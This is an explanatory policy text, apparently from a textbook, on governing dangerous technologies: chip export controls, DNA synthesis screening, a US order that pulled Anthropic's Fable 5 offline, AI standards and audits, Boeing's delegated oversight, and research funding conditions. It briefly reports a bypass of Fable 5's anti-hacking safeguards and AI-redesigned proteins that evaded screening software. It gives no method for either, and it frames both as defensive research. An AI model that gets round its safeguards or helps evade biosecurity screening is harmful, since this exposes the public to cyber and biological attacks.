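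S&P Global reports that BIS had $122 million for enforcement when it asked Congress for $301 million in July 2026. The $122 million was about 1% of the reported value of Megaspeed's deals. Export-control law allows a civil fine of twice the value of an illegal sale. If a smuggler's profit is 40% of that value, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of being fined is above 20%. Prison sentences of up to 20 years add to the deterrent, but a shell company in another country may have no assets to seize and no director whom US authorities can arrest.

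The controls have still hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative and, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*, plans to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly three-quarters of an H200's rated processing performance, so this output would equal about 450,000 H200s, fewer than half the number of chips in the smuggling estimate. If both figures are roughly right, China's progress is weaker evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia than it first appears.

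China's position in AI models is stronger. The two open-weight models that the AI Security Institute found to be only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks are Chinese. The chip controls may still have slowed China down, since nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. But the small gap does show that denying a country chips can delay it by months without keeping it from dangerous capabilities for long. Developers can also catch up with fewer chips by training a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

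### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a company a sequence of letters, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. A careful provider compares each order with a database of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Many harmless organisms share genes with harmful ones, so a biologist reviews any worrying match the software finds and decides whether it is a false alarm. The provider also checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether the order fits its work. It can ask questions, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

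DNA providers are well placed to catch misuse, but DNA meets the conditions for leverage less well than uranium does. There are dozens of providers worldwide, and some laboratories own machines that print DNA. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut competitors. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen orders and customers. The group has estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity, which leaves many alternatives for a customer who wants to avoid them.

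Governments have mostly asked providers to screen without requiring it. The United States issued guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023, and has also tried to make screening a condition of research grants. American law separately restricts who may possess some complete viral genomes. A 2026 bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require providers to screen. The British government's guidance of October 2024 is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require providers in the EU to screen, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on it first.

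Tests of providers have found serious gaps. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. The orders were lawful, the FBI knew about them, and they came from a biosecurity organisation, so some providers might have been more suspicious of a stranger. The result is still poor because the organisation did no laboratory work and had no obvious use for the material.

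In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers on an update. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs that computer analysis suggested were most likely to work, but the researchers did not make the proteins to check.

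Even good screening can fail if providers work alone. Suppose every provider catches 95% of dangerous orders, and a customer whom one provider refuses can simply try the next. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 providers ships the order is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the first provider alerted all the others when it refused an order, the customer would succeed only when that provider missed the order, which happens 5% of the time. Sharing refusals would therefore reduce the risk far more than a modest improvement in any one company's software. But competitors would have to exchange information about customers, and they may reasonably worry about privacy and about blacklisting an innocent scientist.

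### The order against Anthropic

A developer needs permission to serve its customers even if it ships nothing and only sells access to a model over the internet. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

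Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking, and that the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company shut out all users because it could not check their nationality.

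The government considered the weakness grave. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions anonymous reports of fears that a group linked to China might exploit the weakness.

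Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known. It warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

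On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fatimah (2026) puts their number at more than 100 in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with official testers, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses and computing power for joint research.

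Anthropic had strong financial reasons to settle. Growth figures from its securities filing, reported by Fortune, imply revenue of about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the shutdown cost it a tenth of that for 18 days, it lost about $230 million, or 230 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Commerce could also easily detect a breach, because Anthropic ran the servers and anyone could see whether the model was available.

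It is less clear that the order made the public much safer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI made such assessments for Commerce. Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which officials had considered too weak for the model to stay online.

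### Legal doubts

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and they often precede public rules. Using one to cover every foreigner in the world was new. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global reports.

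Lawyers questioned whether the law allowed controls this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in specific countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for excluding Canadian civilians.

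It was also doubtful whether using a model counted as exporting it. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer, not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January the House had passed a bill to cover remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power to do so.

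Commerce could have answered that distillation lets users extract some of a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States isn't an export, even though an expert may be able to reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein, however, called the legal framework at least superficially plausible, since some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled information.

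A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the need for a ruling. The November chip rule avoids the problem by requiring a licence for the physical chips that a data centre uses. It also abolished the control-list category for model weights, which was the part of Commerce's rules that came closest to covering an AI model.

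### Choosing who may use a model

After the order, the government asked OpenAI on 25 June to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but could not explain how officials made their choices.

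The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that officials were only pursuing a grudge against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. But officials had treated the two companies differently. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that officials issued no order after OpenAI released a cybersecurity model on 22 June, though it scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Officials may have had a good reason, such as better control over who could use OpenAI's model, but without published criteria neither the companies nor the public could tell.

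The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended in early July. In *Scoop* (2026), a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies made their own release decisions. Later that month, Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report of a new programme, Gold Eagle, under which a central government body would decide which partners got new models. Constantin notes that the White House called participation voluntary but that CNBC's sources disagreed.

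Trump's executive order of 2 June had also described early government access to models as voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. In Fortune (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime. That seems accurate, since an AI developer has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal, whereas the FDA explains its refusals to drug companies.

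The June order shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days, far faster than it could pass a law. Commerce used a power designed mainly to keep sensitive goods from particular foreign buyers, so it had little legal guidance on how dangerous a model must be to be stopped, or what would make it safe enough to return. The order worked only because Anthropic kept the model on servers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies, and export rules generally exempt technology that is already public. Commerce could try to stop a developer before publication, but only if officials learned about the model in time and the developer was within American jurisdiction.

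## Standards, voluntary commitments and audits

Commerce had no agreed safety measure when it blocked Fable 5. Such measures usually come from people who cannot enforce them. A standard is a published technical specification for a product or for how an organisation works. A code of practice sets out steps that companies can take to meet a duty, often one that a law states only in general terms. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct. In an audit, an outside party checks whether an organisation does what a rule, standard or promise requires.

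An audit is only as demanding as the standard or commitment it checks compliance with. If a developer promises to test its models once a year but promises nothing about the results, it passes by testing them annually, even if the results are alarming.

### How voluntary rules gain force

A company can ignore a standard without consequence until somebody with leverage relies on it. Legislators, for example, can write it into law. In 1915, when steam boilers often exploded, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published rules for building them, and US states gradually made the rules compulsory.

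Buyers and business partners can also insist on a standard. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote one for protecting card data, and a shop that doesn't meet it can face fines through its bank or lose the ability to take cards. AI suppliers face similar demands from business customers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines an established check of a company's security controls with certification of its AI agents, which the certifier retests every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from demand for them.

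Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but following common industry practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few owners supplied them at the time. Insurers can charge less to cover a company that meets a standard, or refuse to cover one that doesn't.

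### How committees write standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, usually the national standards body. Somebody proposes a standard, the members of a technical committee vote on whether to start, and experts they nominate write a draft. National members then comment and vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

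The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (which handles electrical technology), work in much the same way, but their members must adopt each finished European standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Seven European Commission officials observe its work but do not vote or draft standards.

ISO and the European bodies do not pay the experts, so a company that can spare an engineer for years of meetings has an advantage over a charity that can't. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. The European Commission, replying to a European Ombudsman inquiry, cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half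 of the experts. Both figures might be accurate, since a consultant could describe herself as independent. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer or clients.

The Commission argued that industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. That is reasonable, but the same companies will have to pay for whatever the standards require. The EU tries to correct the imbalance with grants, including an average of €1.37 million a year to a consumer association for its work on all kinds of standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more transparent (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

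### Harmonised standards and the delayed AI rules

EU product laws usually state a goal, such as adequate accuracy or human oversight, and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, then checks the result against the law. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard, and products that meet it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

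Companies can still comply without using harmonised standards, but they then have to show that their own method satisfies the law. The difference is larger for some products, such as AI systems that identify people by their faces. A company that sells one can assess it itself if it fully applies harmonised standards, but otherwise needs an outside body to do so. In the model of compliance, a harmonised standard lowers C, the cost of complying, by specifying what the company has to do.

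The Commission requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The newsletter adamleonsmith reported that the standards were due by August 2025 but would slip into 2026. An existing ISO standard for managing AI could not replace them because the Commission judged that its aims and its idea of risk differed fundamentally from those of the AI Act.

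In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up their work on standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national members approved a draft at the consultation stage, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saved time, but a sound objection might change a standard only after companies had begun to use it.

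EN 18286, the first standard to support the EU AI Act, passed on 12 July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The October date was nearly 41 months after the Commission's request and ten weeks after the original deadline for the rules the standard supports. Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

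EN 18286 sets requirements for a company's quality management, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Good procedures on paper do not guarantee a good product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland inspected the quality system of a French maker of breast implants for over a decade, usually announcing its visits. The company hid its use of cheap industrial silicone in many implants until French officials discovered it in 2010.

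The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the lack of finished technical standards as the main reason. The amendment also delayed the rules for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Most systems already on sale when the rules begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so the delay also spares many products launched during the extra months.

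The Commission wanted the duties to begin only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready, or on a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Fixed dates are better for enforcement, because if duties begin only when a standard is ready, any company with experts on the standards committee can postpone them by working slowly. With a fixed date, the company has to work out how to comply even if the standard is late. But legislators have now moved the date once, so companies may reasonably expect them to move it again.

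### The EU code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models, which the delayed standards do not cover, have a code of practice instead. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under it, signatories promise to write a safety framework, assess each model before release, send the AI Office a report on it, and use outside evaluators in most cases. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

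The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the law and demonstrate its compliance some other way. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The code therefore gives developers a modest incentive to sign, which depends on the AI Office's power to enforce the act.

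The code lets each company that signs it make one of the most important choices, how much risk is acceptable. The company explains its reasons to the AI Office, which can challenge a weak threshold but has no number in the code to cite.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

Leading developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, describes tests for it and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before releasing a model with that ability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that the frameworks contain firm promises to withhold a model if the safeguards are missing, and name the people who decide.

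Developers have kept some of these promises. In May 2025, after inconclusive tests for biological and chemical misuse, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its framework required. Those safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the framework's security requirement to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Both decisions were public and complied with the framework, because the company could rewrite it.

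Companies have also failed to keep promises. xAI told governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that it would publish a safety framework, but it missed its own deadline of May 2025 and published one that August. Four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pause commitments by July 2026, which is more serious because a promise to pause is useful only if developers keep it under competitive pressure.

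Mengesha points to a clause in Anthropic's policy that helps to explain this. It allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches the same dangerous ability without them. The clause is understandable, because one careful company may achieve little by holding back alone. But if every developer adopted it, the least careful one would set the level of safety for all of them.

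Mengesha also criticises the frameworks for concentrating on prevention. They barely cover how companies, governments and operators of essential services would work together if a model escaped control or helped to cause a disaster. Mengesha proposes a public register in which each organisation would file its planned response to set scenarios, so that others could find gaps beforehand. Under one version, a company would forfeit a bond if it failed to act as it had promised.

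### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of checks. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

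The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

In December the companies agreed on 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team, hiring the outside auditor and announcing a timetable for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

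Each company will therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to set the standards it will be audited against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Clear dates are still an improvement on the original accord, which had none. By February, journalists will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether it has set its standards.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and disclosure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them probably had security measures they hadn't disclosed, so the low scores show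 a lack of public evidence more than a lack of security. An outside auditor with access to the companies' systems could check which measures were in place.

Breaking the accord could also have consequences not stated in its text. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had. The administration can also create difficulties for a developer without using the accord, as it did for Anthropic in June.

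### Auditors and who pays them

The governor of Illinois signed an act in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Few people are fully qualified to do this work. An accountant can check whether a company followed a procedure and kept honest records, but may not recognise a badly designed test of a model's hacking skills. A specialist evaluator such as METR can judge the test but may have little experience of examining how a large company makes decisions. Desai argues that an audit needs both kinds of expertise, and that the accord does not define the auditor's qualifications or independence. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then certify them. It could also agree to examine only a few risks, and customers might take its favourable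 report as approval of the whole model.

Payment creates a further problem. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report would give the developer a 50% chance of switching to another auditor, honesty costs the firm

0.5 × 5 × $2 million = $5 million

on average. If there is only a 5% chance that anybody will ever expose a soft report, the firm must expect to lose more than $100 million on exposure before honesty pays. Many audit firms are not worth that much.

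A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested whether changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed in a 2013 paper that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

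This is strong evidence that paying auditors differently can make them more honest and companies safer. The approach may be harder to apply to AI, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions a second time, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Repeat checks would work best on narrower questions, such as whether a company ran a test before release or stored its model where the security plan required.

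Financial auditing offers a compromise in which companies pay their auditors, but an independent committee of directors has to hire them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made lead auditors rotate every five years and created a board to inspect audit firms. The White House accord has a committee similar to the one that hires financial auditors, but it doesn't restrict consulting, require rotation or provide for inspections of auditors.

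### Boeing's own inspectors

US aviation has delegated more of its oversight than most industries. The law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. While this system was in place, only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between March 2009 and the end of 2018.

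About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that acted for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The aircraft they handled included the 737 MAX, which had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

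At first, MCAS could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees for low-speed flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA documents explaining the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. By then, the agency had handed much of the relevant approval work to Boeing. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two new aircraft, which crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

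A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had the regulator's authority, but Boeing controlled their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

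Keeping all the checks inside the FAA might have exposed the MAX's design fault earlier, but the agency also made a poor decision with information it had. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX in March 2019, after the second crash and after China, the EU and others had done so.

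In 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but changed the terms. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees can contact FAA staff directly. Supervisors who interfere with their work face fines. The agency must also review new safety-critical features itself before delegating work on them.

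The FAA also took over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and the FAA responded by limiting how many MAXs Boeing could build each month. It could do this because it had never delegated its power over Boeing's right to produce aircraft. In September 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production quality, it let the company's staff resume some of the final inspections, alternating weeks with the FAA.

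## Research funding and government purchasing

A government can influence a laboratory it pays without any of the FAA's powers over Boeing. It attaches conditions to the money, and the laboratory loses the money if it breaks them. Leverage of this kind is the ability to withhold a payment that the recipient wants. It doesn't reach anyone who never needed the payment, and it weakens when somebody else is willing to pay. In the model of compliance, the loss from refusing is roughly

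L = payment withheld − money available elsewhere

Suppose a university laboratory would lose a $2 million grant if it refused the funder's safety rules, but could get $1.5 million from a foundation that sets no conditions. Refusing would cost it $500,000, so it will accept the rules if following them costs less than that, and otherwise change funders.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that this recombinant DNA could make a common gut bacterium cause a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met the following February at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger.

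The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, could punish scientists who ignored the Asilomar agreement, while the meeting's participants could not. In June 1976 it issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed cabinets, and banned a few kinds of experiment. For some work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

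Local biosafety committees do most of the checking. Each institution appoints at least five people, two of them from outside, to review proposed experiments. Members often review their own colleagues, which might make them lenient, but they have a good reason to enforce the rules because the NIH can suspend funding for all recombinant DNA research at an institution after one scientist breaks them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his department, even though he had done the experiments abroad.

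The NIH later extended the guidelines to privately funded experiments at any institution that took its money for such research. A company with no NIH grants was still free to ignore them. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have closed this gap, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone there, and many companies elsewhere followed them voluntarily, partly to discourage legislation.

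The rules slowed some scientists down. In 1978 a Harvard team had to go to a British military laboratory to get the strictest containment for its attempt to clone the human insulin gene. Genentech, a start-up with private investors, worked with scientists who built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines restricted much less. It announced success that September. Genentech's advantage came more from this method than from its private funding.

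The feared epidemics never came, but this is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented them, because later experiments suggested that most of the work had been safer than people thought. The NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s. The guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 the NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, strengthen the local committees and remove "red tape for low-risk research". The public had until 19 October to respond.

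### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. People often call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new ability. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains to watch, while critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape and start a pandemic.

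In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing risky proposals before funding them. The department could review only the projects that funding agencies sent it, and they sent only a handful over the next several years.

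Another weakness is that institutions can argue that a funder's rules do not cover work it did not pay for. In 2022 researchers at Boston University attached the spike protein of the Omicron variant to an early strain of the Covid-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, compared with 100% for the early strain. NIH officials said that the university should have consulted them. The university replied that it had no duty to consult them because it had paid for the experiment itself. Its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work.

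The US Department of Health and Human Services has used its power to withhold money, but slowly. EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, passed NIH funds to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one experiment there, mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original, and the NIH found that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. In January 2025, more than five years after the experiment, the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

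On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The policy was due within 120 days, but the White House published it in July 2026, about ten months late.

The 12-page policy covers all pathogens, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. It bans funding for seven categories of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. Scientists may not use federal money to revive extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, or to create "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. An independent board will replace the funding agencies in reviewing other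 projects that might qualify as dangerous. Offenders can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

The 2025 order allows the government to treat a scientist's violation as the university's own. If a university receives $500 million a year in federal life-science grants, a five-year ban on those grants would cost it $2.5 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that is an expected loss of $2.5 million, more than many individual projects are worth, so a cautious administrator may block any experiment that even slightly resembles a prohibited one.

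This makes vague wording harmful. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording would complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said in an interview reprinted by 虎嗅网 that the policy could be too lax or too strict. 虎嗅网 also reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 would remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is doubtful that all of them are among the most dangerous experiments.

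The policy gave agencies 120 days, ending by late November 2026, to issue detailed instructions. The policy does not cover laboratories that use only private money. The administration plans legislation for them, as Trump's order envisaged, but Congress would have to pass it. Grants can also be used to make laboratories buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders, but this too leaves out privately funded laboratories.

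### Paying for safety research

Frontier AI developers do not depend on research grants, so AI safety funders mostly pay outside researchers to study the developers' products. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over the next five months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributed about $34 million in 2025, most of it for work on AI.

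The UK's AI Security Institute, a public funder, has £66 million a year and spends much of it on its own research. It also leads the Alignment Project, a grant programme that had £27 million by February 2026, including a contribution from OpenAI.

Together these sums come to roughly $200 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, more than 400 times as much. The comparison is crude because the grants cover different periods, the total leaves out smaller funders, Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine, and developers also fund their own safety research. Still, no reasonable correction would bring the two figures close.

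Governments spend more on biosecurity. BARDA, a US agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological attacks, had a budget of about $1 billion in 2024. But public money can disappear after an election. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 of the agency's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. Coefficient Giving is among the most important private funders in this field too. It gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological weapons, $19.5 million in 2019 alone.

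Funders can use small sums to decide which questions people study and which organisations exist to study them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The centre's analysts mapped the supply chain for advanced chips before the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. METR, which evaluates AI models, won $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from rich donors. Without such grants, developers and governments would have fewer evaluators to call on.

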